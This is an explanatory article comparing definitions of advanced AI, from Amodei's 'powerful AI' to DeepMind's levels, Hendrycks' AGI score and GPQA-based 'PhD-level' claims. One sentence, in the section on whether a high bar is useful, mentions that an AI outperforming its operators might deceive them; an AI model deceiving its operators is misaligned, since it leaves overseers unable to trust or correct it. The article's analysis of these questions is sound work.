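# Expert-Level and Genius-Level Standards for AI: Amodei's "Powerful AI" and Similar Definitions

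## What Amodei means by "powerful AI"

Definitions of advanced artificial intelligence usually compare a machine with people. Many use an ordinary adult or a typical worker as the standard, while others use the best living specialists. The best-known definition with the higher standard comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of the essay is about what AI might do for health, poverty and peace if all goes well, and the definition takes up barely a page. "Powerful AI" and Amodei's summary of it, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", now appear in policy submissions and newspaper headlines.

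Several terms come up constantly in debates about such definitions. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-like ability, though authors disagree on how broad and how good it must be. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in practically all fields. A definition's reference group is the people the AI is compared with, such as skilled adults, PhD holders or Nobel laureates. Its breadth rule is the share of fields or abilities (some, most or all) in which the AI must meet the standard. Both matter, because a pocket calculator beats every laureate at arithmetic but can do little else. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person prompting it at each step.

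Amodei deliberately avoids the term AGI. In a footnote he calls it imprecise and objects to the science fiction and hype associated with it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also finds the term imprecise, describing an "illusion of consensus" in which people who share the term wrongly assume they share a goal. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told CNBC that AI has already passed AGI by some definitions, most clearly in coding, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). AGI is not much use as a threshold if whether a system has reached it depends on the definition.

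The same footnote offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as a second name for powerful AI. Taken literally, that is a lower bar, since universities and companies employ hundreds of thousands of experts in science and engineering, while the Nobel committees pick about a dozen people a year. It is also narrower, because it leaves out writing novels, which Amodei's definition mentions. He treats the two names as interchangeable and acknowledges that people may disagree about the definition itself. It is probably best to read the definition as a rough description of a level of ability, written for one essay, and then to see how much of it a tester could use.

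### The six properties as conditions

Amodei expects powerful AI to probably resemble the large language models of 2024, the text-trained networks behind chatbots. He says it might consist of several interacting models, so a group of specialised models would count if together they had the six properties he lists. The table states each property as a condition and marks whether it concerns what the system can do (ability), what people have connected it to (access) or how much of it can run (quantity).

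| Property | Condition to check | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Outdoes a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields; for example, proves unsolved theorems, writes extremely good novels and builds difficult codebases from scratch | Ability |
| Interfaces | Works through text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and does every remote task these allow better than the most capable people | Access and ability |
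| Autonomy | Completes tasks of hours, days or weeks alone, asking for clarification when it needs to | Ability |
| Equipment | Has no body, but controls existing tools, robots and laboratory instruments through a computer | Mostly access |
| Copies and speed | The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Quantity |
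| Organisation | Copies work separately on unrelated tasks, or together on one as people would | Quantity if separate, ability if together |

The right-hand column matters when someone reports that AI meets most of the conditions, because a system could meet several of them and still be a mediocre scientist. A company can connect a model to a browser or a laboratory robot without making it more intelligent, and the number of copies depends on the size of the datacenter. Amodei says in a footnote that AI systems already ran at roughly the required speed in 2024, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps 20. Nearly all of the definition's difficulty comes from the ability conditions, which are also the most loosely worded.

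Amodei's comparison with a Nobel laureate can be read in two ways. He names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, but there is no Nobel Prize in programming, mathematics or engineering. One reading compares the AI with an actual laureate working outside the prize field. That test is easy, because a laureate in medicine is usually much worse at writing software than a competent software engineer. The other reading compares the AI in each field with people of laureate standing in that field. That test is far harder, and no single person could pass it. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* makes this point about a similar standard, top-expert ability across all cognitive tasks, which it says large collections of experts have but no one human does.

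The harder reading fits the text better. Amodei's examples include proving unsolved theorems, which a laureate in medicine cannot ordinarily do, and "genius" would be an odd word for a system that only outperformed biologists at programming. But he never says that he means the harder reading, and a company that wanted to announce success could choose the easier one without misquoting him.

A Nobel Prize is also difficult to use as a measure because it recognizes a discovery, sometimes one made decades earlier, and depends partly on luck and timing. Amodei wants to compare "pure intelligence", which he explains as a general problem-solving capability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He leaves open the old dispute over whether this is one thing or several. Laureates are not tested on this capability, so a tester has to judge the work it produces, and the work in Amodei's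 examples varies a great deal in difficulty. Mathematicians prove new theorems every week, most of them minor, so proving an "unsolved" theorem is a very low standard unless the theorem is specified. Readers also differ on which novels are extremely good.

Amodei's definition requires breadth across "most relevant fields", but "most" could mean just over half or nearly all, and he does not say what the fields must be relevant to. His list of fields ends in "etc." and omits chemistry, which surely belongs. It also omits economics and politics, although the essay has whole sections on poverty and governance.

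The interface property starts with what the system can access, but ends by requiring it to do all its remote tasks with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". These tasks include giving directions to people, ordering materials, directing experiments and making videos. This is a higher bar than the one for intelligence, because the system must beat the best person alive at each task, and must do so at all tasks instead of most. Read strictly, the requirement would exclude a system that outclassed every living biologist if any film director still made better videos. Amodei can hardly have meant that, but the literal wording brings powerful AI close to superintelligence.

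The autonomy property uses a different and much lower standard, the "smart employee". It is also unclear whether the "hours, days, or weeks" refer to human time or the AI's time. A system working at 10 times human speed would finish a 40-hour week of human work in four hours, and one working at 100 times human speed would finish it in 24 minutes. If the tasks must occupy the AI itself for weeks, they would take a person months or years. Amodei doesn't give a success rate either. He included both details when he described actual progress in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work with 50% reliability. Specifying human time and reliability makes the condition testable. Employers expect employees to complete well over half of their assignments, so powerful AI would presumably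 need a success rate well above 50%.

The remaining conditions don't specify a level of skill. A system could meet the condition on controlling laboratory equipment by starting a centrifuge through a computer or by running a month of experiments without spoiling a sample. Once the computers exist, running many copies on separate tasks requires almost nothing more, but getting them to work together does. The phrase "in the same way humans would collaborate" doesn't specify how well they must do so, since it covers both effective and ineffective teams.

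### What the copies and the speed add up to

The number of copies multiplied by their speed gives the number of people whose work they equal. One million copies at 10 times human speed do the work of 10 million people, or of 100 million at 100 times human speed. Amodei writes "millions", so the total could be several times larger. If the copies never stop, it grows by another factor of about four, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them.

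This is where the word "country" comes from. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only hours, and the speed in Amodei's footnote is for reading and writing. A system that needs 40 pages of reasoning to settle what an expert sees at a glance is not working at 100 times the expert's pace, even if it writes 100 times as fast. Failed attempts also use up hours. Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people.

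Multiplying copies by speed also obscures a difference between them. Extra copies help with work that can be split into parts, while extra speed also helps with work that must be done in sequence. Ten million copies at human speed supply as many hours of work as one million at 10 times human speed. But if a proof needs a long chain of steps, each dependent on the one before, the fast copies can finish it in a tenth of the time. The extra slow copies don't help because they have nothing to work on until the previous step is ready.

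Neither helps with waiting. Imagine a project that costs a human team six years of thinking and four years of waiting for cell cultures, animals and patients. If *T* is the thinking time, *W* the waiting time and *s* the speed of the AI, the project takes

*T*/*s* + *W*

years. At 10 times human speed that is 0.6 + 4, or 4.6 years. At 100 times it is 4.06 years. The first tenfold increase saves more than five years and the next one about six months, and no further increase can bring the total below four. Amodei makes room for this in the property itself, where he adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold the system back.

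### What the definition is for

Amodei needed a threshold because his essay forecasts what will happen in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI first exists. He sets aside the question of when that will be. He guesses that those years will bring as much progress in biology and medicine as human scientists would have made in 50 to 100 years.

Amodei's forecast lies between two positions that he rejects. The first is that superior intelligence would improve itself and transform the world within seconds or days. He responds by pointing to physical and practical limits, such as the time needed to build hardware or run biological experiments. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems on which a large group of very clever people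 would drastically speed up progress. He expects the truth to be a mixture of the two that varies by task and field.

Amodei describes that variation with an idea from economics. Economists call the gain from one more unit of something its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains almost nothing from another pilot. Amodei proposes to speak of the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

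Amodei names five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. The outside world moves at its own speed, and cells and animals don't grow faster because the experimenter is smarter. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends forecasts of their behaviour only slightly. People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Finally, no amount of intelligence can change the laws of physics. Some of these limits loosen over longer periods. A clever biologist might find a way to learn in a dish what used to require live animals, and clever physicists could build a bigger accelerator sooner.

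Amodei expects a tenfold gain in biology, even though most of these obstacles apply there, because he thinks a shortage of talent limits the number of major discoveries. He argues that roughly one such discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects are also often small and neglected, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. This evidence is suggestive but too thin to establish his conclusion. Researchers who make one great discovery get better laboratories and students, which may also help explain why they make more, and hindsight makes delays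 look avoidable.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold speed-up. The two cases differ because experiments take time to finish, and ten years is long enough for several rounds, each building on the last, while one year is not. With enough time for those rounds, millions of copies of the AI can pursue many lines of research in parallel.

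The argument could be too optimistic or too cautious. If thinking and physical work are complements, like pilots and planes, the gains from AI must level off however many geniuses the datacenter holds, and even a tenfold gain may be too much to expect. On the other hand, no civilisation has ever directed many times its total intellectual effort at a single bottleneck, so it seems premature to be confident that there is no way around it. Amodei also applies the argument to AI research. In the 2024 essay he expects powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will soon limit progress. By January 2026 he was putting much more weight on that feedback loop.

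Medical regulation shows how much one human constraint can slow progress. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives 7 to 8 years as the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the American or European regulatory system, and warns that AI will overload that system unless governments reform it. At that pace, about one generation of drugs could get through in 5 to 10 years. Amodei had partly answered this concern in 2024, when he noted that treatments that work very well get through faster and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

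The purpose of the definition helps clarify its vaguest word, "relevant". If the threshold is the starting point for forecasts about biology, medicine and the other areas, the relevant fields ought to be the ones that drive progress there. A system that outdid every living mathematician but could not plan an experiment should not count as reaching the threshold for biology. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Amodei told Patel that his one bit of fundamental uncertainty concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He is almost certain that AI will be able to do them, but the doubt is awkward because the definition includes novels among its examples and the forecast for biology depends mostly on discoveries like CRISPR.

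### Lower and higher versions

Some later versions of the definition are weaker than the original, and others are stronger. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House recommendations on AI policy that defined powerful AI as having intellectual capabilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel laureates across most disciplines. Anthropic kept the requirements for interfaces, autonomy and control of equipment, but no longer required more skill than the most capable humans. It also left out the requirements that the system run as many copies, work faster than humans and have its copies collaborate. A single system that matched laureates at ordinary human speed would therefore qualify, although it would not be the "country of geniuses" that Amodei described.

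*The Adolescence of Technology*, which concerns the risks of AI, repeats the six properties almost word for word. Amodei then asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a literal country of geniuses appears. Its 50 million people are all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", and it can take ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of the world can take.

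He does not show where the 50 million comes from. Five million copies at 10 times human speed would equal 50 million people, but then the ten-to-one advantage counts the speed a second time. If there are 50 million copies, each 10 times as fast as a person, they supply the hours of 500 million people. The same passage describes AI systems as operating "hundreds of times faster than humans", but the definition a few paragraphs earlier gives 10 to 100 times. The figures are meant to help readers picture the danger and are too loose for much calculation.

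The press mostly repeated the picture. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described machines with Nobel-winning genius across numerous sectors. *Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) ran under a headline predicting that every AI cluster would have "the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". That wording lowers the ability from far above any laureate's to equal to a laureate's, and it turns a supposition about a single country into a prediction about every cluster.

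The picture raises the bar in substance, although the six properties are formally unchanged and Amodei himself calls the analogy imperfect. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" could mean smarter than a typical one, whereas "any" includes the best of them, and "much" adds a margin. The mention of statesmen brings in political skill, which was not in the list of fields, and the limit to "most relevant fields" has gone. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei writes of AI that is "more capable than everyone" as if this were the same threshold. He has a reason for not worrying about the gap. In a footnote, he accepts that AI has a different profile of strengths and weaknesses from humans, but argues that it is improving fairly uniformly, so the unevenness may not matter in the end.

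If he is wrong about that, a system could meet one version of the definition and not the other. It could outdo laureates in biology, mathematics and programming, run in millions of fast copies, and still be poor at diplomacy or at judging whom to trust. On a lenient reading of the interface property, it would be powerful AI and his timeline for medicine could begin, but it would not be the country that the national security adviser has to worry about.

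## Where other definitions set the bar

Amodei compares AI with Nobel laureates but requires it to beat them only in most relevant fields. Other authors compare AI with a more ordinary group but require it to have every ability that group has. Beyond ability, some authors also require the AI to work without supervision, and a few include its economic effect in their definitions.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

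In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold, grading systems by performance and by generality. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. Competent means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert the 90th, and Virtuoso (called Exceptional in later versions of the paper) the 99th. Superhuman means better than everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so they would compare an AI's English writing only with that of people literate and fluent in English.

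A narrow system can reach any level at its one task, and Morris and colleagues rate the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman. They rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging overall. They base ratings on what a system can do, even if no one has deployed it. They grade autonomy separately, on a scale from a tool under full human control to an independent agent.

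The word "most" is again imprecise. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, and they decline to name a figure. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that the scale has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general, and propose five. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates families of definitions by how well they could settle a dispute about AGI. It rates the DeepMind scale highly for treating generality and autonomy explicitly, but marks it down because nobody has fixed a procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. That choice remains tied to DeepMind, which builds some of the systems to be graded.

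The 99th percentile is far below the level of a Nobel laureate. At most three people can share a science prize, so physics, chemistry and medicine together produce no more than nine laureates a year, or 270 in thirty years. Suppose a million scientists work in those fields, which is probably too few. The top 1% is then 10,000 people. Even if all 270 laureates were still working, they would make up less than 3% of that group, and the line between laureates and everyone else would fall at about the 99.97th percentile. The top 1% is much larger in writing because so many people have the skill. If a billion adults are fluent and literate in English, ten million of them write better than a system at the 99th percentile.

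The comparison is rough, since laureates may be ordinary at many tasks in their own field, but it places Amodei's standard somewhere between DeepMind's top two levels. A company could truthfully report 99th-percentile performance in science even if thousands of living scientists were better than its system.

### Outperforming workers, experts and everyone

The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires autonomy, but its reference group is just "humans", which could mean the average worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues read it strictly and place it at their Virtuoso level. It is also unclear whether the work includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues suspect it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its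 robotics division in 2021. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which uses the term AGI without defining it.

An AI system might outperform people at valuable work without earning money from it, for instance if the law reserves the job for humans. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly went further and considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to check but is a poor measure of intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions too.

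The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes autonomy part of the definition of several tiers of AI. His expert-competitive AI does most tasks as well as human experts and has significant but limited autonomy. Full AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at the level of top experts or above, learns efficiently, and applies what it learns to new areas. Superintelligence far exceeds human ability in all domains, including the combined expertise of humanity. In March 2025 Aguirre thought that OpenAI's o3 model, given the right tools, might already be expert-competitive in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences, but he had no examples of the higher tiers.

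Aguirre illustrates superintelligence with a minimum case of many AGIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, that run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well. In a footnote, he connects this with Amodei's country of geniuses. Amodei's threshold for powerful AI would therefore already count as superintelligence for Aguirre if the copies coordinated well enough. This is because Aguirre counts speed and numbers toward superintelligence, while Amodei lists them as separate properties.

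Philosophers have mostly been interested in intelligence above the human range. In a 2010 paper on the possibility that machines will design ever more intelligent machines, David Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI that is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The terms work well in his argument about successive generations of machines. They are harder to apply to an actual system because they assume an overall ranking of intelligence and include no rule for combining strengths and weaknesses. Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence does specify breadth, requiring an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

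### Every ability a person has

A definition can use a more modest reference group and still be demanding. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on human cognitive tests. The ten broad abilities, which include reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, are each worth 10% of the total score. An AI counts as AGI if it scores 100% on tasks like those psychologists give people.

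GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4% out of a possible 10% for visual processing. Both models scored zero for storing new information in long-term memory. In August 2026, the project's website still had no scores for newer models. The equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and a total can hide a crippling weakness. They give the example of an AI that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and compare it to a person with amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

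DeepMind has moved in a similar direction. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, across ten faculties that include attention, learning and social cognition. They are most interested in whether a system beats the median person, and then whether it reaches the 99th percentile, on all ten. This comparison group is less demanding than the skilled adults in DeepMind's 2023 scale, but a system must now meet the standard in every faculty rather than on most tasks.

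DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also requires AGI to have every human cognitive ability, but he compares it with the most capable people, including the most creative. His thought experiment is to test whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The date makes this fairer than it sounds, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had realised that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. The system would have most of the ideas and evidence it needed, and would have to work out how they fit together.

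Running the test would be difficult. Someone would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, and far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so a system might fail only because it had too little data. The question could also give away the main idea, for example by asking for a theory in which matter curves spacetime. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed, so we would learn very little from a failure about how good a system is. Burnell and colleagues are wary of testing creativity at all, because people disagree about whether truly novel work is any good. They propose testing related abilities instead, such as switching between ways of thinking.

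### One system under each definition

The table classifies a hypothetical system under each definition. The system is better at mathematics and programming than any living person. In most other desk work it performs like an expert at the 90th percentile, and in basic abilities such as vision and hearing it matches a well-educated adult. It can work alone for several days, but it loses whatever it has learned by the following week, and keeping notes only partly makes up for this.

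| Definition | Compared with | Breadth rule | Also required | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: powerful AI | Nobel laureates | Most relevant fields | Autonomy, access, fast copies | No, too few fields |
| Morris and colleagues: Expert AGI | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | Nothing | Yes, unless retention is compulsory |
| OpenAI: AGI | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy | Depends on which humans and which work |
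| Aguirre: expert-competitive AI | Human experts | Most tasks | Some autonomy | Yes |
| Aguirre: full AGI | Top human experts | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Full autonomy, efficient learning | No |
| Aguirre: superintelligence | Humanity's combined expertise | All domains | Nothing further | No |
| Chalmers: AI+ | The most intelligent human | None | Nothing | Unclear |
| Chalmers: AI++ | Far beyond that person | None | Nothing | No |
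| Bostrom: superintelligence | Humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all domains | Nothing | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | A well-educated adult | All ten abilities | Nothing | No, because of memory |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the median | Adults with secondary education | All ten faculties | Nothing | Probably not, because of memory |
| Hassabis: AGI | The most creative humans | All cognitive capabilities | Nothing | No |

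A system can meet a definition based on Nobel laureates without meeting one based on well-educated adults, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the developers improve the system until it also beats the best biologists and engineers. It then leads in four of the five fields that Amodei names, all except writing. That is surely most of them, so it passes his test of intelligence. Yet it still fails the test based on a well-educated adult, because it does not remember what it learned last week, as ordinary adults do. If a different system matched a well-educated adult in all ten abilities but had no expertise in anything, Hendrycks and colleagues would call it AGI, while Aguirre would not even call it expert-competitive.

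Some of the verdicts depend on details of testing. The memory tasks in *A Definition of AGI* include questions about yesterday's conversation and about a film from last weekend. The system would pass the first and might fail the second, so its total score would be between 90% and 100%. In DeepMind's newer framework, Burnell and colleagues count knowledge of the world as part of memory, and an AI usually has an enormous amount of it. If testers averaged the memory tasks, that knowledge might lift the system above the median person even though it forgets everything new.

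The definitions also differ on how far notes can make up for poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so a good enough filing system would count as part of its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of workarounds, arguing that feeding a model long records of past work is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Employers care mainly about whether the work gets done, and a system with excellent notes but poor underlying memory might satisfy OpenAI's definition.

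The example is realistic. The consultancy Forrester assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after its release in September 2026. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the model taught itself to solve unfamiliar games and wrote its own software tools, but it lost what it had learned at the end of each run.

### Whether a high bar is useful

The main argument for a high bar is that only very capable systems would have the largest consequences. Morris and colleagues associate widespread job displacement with Expert AGI. They associate most of the concern about human extinction with the two levels above it, where an AI that outperforms its operators might also deceive them. Amodei's forecast for biology also depends on a high bar, because a million copies of an average biologist would not supply the talent he thinks is scarce.

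A high bar should also make it harder to announce success too early. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang made this claim after OpenAI unveiled Astra. He gave no definition, and within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, objected that Huang had offered no evidence either. A high standard helps in such cases only if it is precise, and "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" leaves a lot open to interpretation.

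Forrester makes the opposite complaint, that independent critics keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence instead of admitting that AGI has arrived. It includes Marcus among them because he now relies on ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks are more like superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, but Forrester's own bar is very low. Its "competent" stage requires effective work within one domain under close supervision, whereas Morris and colleagues' Competent level requires the skill of a median practitioner across most cognitive tasks. Forrester also sells advice on planning for AGI, so it has a reason to want planning to start now.

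The more serious objection to a high bar is that AI can have major effects without meeting it. Morris and colleagues think even Competent AGI could bring rapid social change. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, attack critical infrastructure or carry out AI research from start to finish. None of these systems would have to outperform Nobel laureates in most fields. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) sets AGI aside to focus on current and near-term systems.

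High bars are also hard to test. Percentiles come from samples of people, and a sample of a thousand adults will almost certainly contain no Nobel laureate. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a representative sample is unlikely to cover the full range of human ability, so a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny. Requiring the system to beat the best person in the sample doesn't solve this, because that person's score depends heavily on who took part. A tester would have to recruit laureates or find some way to judge the AI's discoveries directly.

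Keeping the high bar seems reasonable for forecasts of scientific discovery like Amodei's. A health ministry worried about engineered pathogens would do better with a threshold for the ability to engineer them, and it should not wait for a system that also meets Amodei's other criteria, such as writing extremely good novels.

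## How to check a "PhD-level" claim

Comparisons with Nobel laureates appear mostly in essays and policy papers. A company launching a new model is more likely to compare it with someone who has a doctorate. "PhD-level" is a marketing phrase, and the evidence for it is usually a score on graduate-level exam questions. A reader who knows what is on the exam and how well people do on it can check such a score much more easily than anything in Amodei's definition.

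### What the companies have claimed

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told an audience at Dartmouth College to expect "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" within about two years. When the interviewer pressed for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say", which meant roughly the end of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* quotes both remarks, but its headline refers to fields rather than tasks. That is a bigger claim, because a field such as chemistry involves many tasks. Golec (2024), in Dartmouth's own account, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, kept to specific tasks.

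Three months later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced the o1 model, reported that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy on a benchmark of physics, biology, and chemistry problems". The post also warned that this did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects".

Elon Musk was less careful in the livestream that launched his company xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. He called the model "better than PhD level in every subject" on academic questions, according to Built In's *Elon Musk's xAI Debuts Grok 4, Claims Major Performance Gains*. Engadget reported that he admitted it sometimes lacked common sense and had not yet discovered any new physics. In the same livestream, he called it smarter than almost all graduate students, according to CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update*. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* also reports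 a claim of near-perfect results on the GRE. These are three different standards, because graduate students have not yet earned a doctorate and Americans take the GRE to get into graduate school.

A month later Sam Altman told journalists that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", as Fortune (2025) reported. By launch day the claim had become "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* (2025). OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), uses the phrase only to describe the model's manner, which it compares to "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". The same post contains better evidence than the slogan. On OpenAI's internal test of work from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases, and the experts did better in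 the rest.

The executives disagreed even about the older models. Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. Altman later compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, in remarks reported in the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Both were describing the same models, so these comparisons are best treated as impressions.

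By late 2026 the leading companies were talking more about work and discoveries. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, stresses professional work and new results in mathematics, and does not use the phrase "PhD-level". Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived, and that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, collected launch claims for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, including that it had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. An intern ranks below a PhD holder, but "intern" describes a job, so passing an exam is not enough to show that a model fits the description.

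### GPQA, the usual evidence

Most of the earlier claims are based on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), an exam of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not give the answer away. The makers then tested the questions on other specialists and on skilled people from outside the field. The outsiders could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they got 34% right. The specialists, who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for errors they identified afterwards.

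Companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder 198-question subset of GPQA. A question qualified only if two specialists answered it correctly and most non-specialists got it wrong. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but the original specialists' scores on the subset aren't a fair human baseline, because the questions were chosen partly for having been answered correctly by them. A fair comparison requires new specialists, and OpenAI recruited some for the o1 launch.

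| Who answered | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing | Either set | 25% |
| Skilled outsiders with web access | Full set | 34% |
| GPT-4, when GPQA came out | Diamond | 39% |
| Specialists with a PhD or studying for one | Full set | 65% |
| PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | Just under 70% |
| o1 (2024) | Diamond | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Diamond | 96.0% |

Guessing inflates the lower scores. If a test-taker knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is

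*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

On that assumption, the outsiders, who scored 34%, knew about 12% of the answers. The corresponding figure is about 60% for OpenAI's PhD holders, about 70% for o1 and about 95% for Astra.

GPQA no longer separates the leading models. The six models in OpenAI's comparison score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a spread of about seven questions. Good scores have also become much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question, and that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004. The cost of the whole exam fell from about $59 to 8 cents, for a score higher than that of OpenAI's PhD holders.

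Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Both figures are for the cost of exam answers. As one reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article, the cost of finished work also includes failed attempts and paying a person to check the result, and that cost probably falls much more slowly.

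### Humanity's Last Exam

As models neared full marks, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. It has 2,500 questions from specialists in mathematics, the sciences, engineering, the humanities and other subjects. The best model scored 8% on the full set when Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

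The progress is real, but the two figures are not quite comparable. Fable 5.2 had tools, such as web search, which the models of early 2025 did not have. The first scores were also low by design, because the makers rejected questions that leading models of the time could already answer. An 8% score was therefore weak evidence of how those models compared with people. The exam also has no human score like GPQA's, so 74.2% cannot show that a model is above or below PhD level. A PhD holder would probably do badly on it, since nearly all the questions would be outside their speciality.

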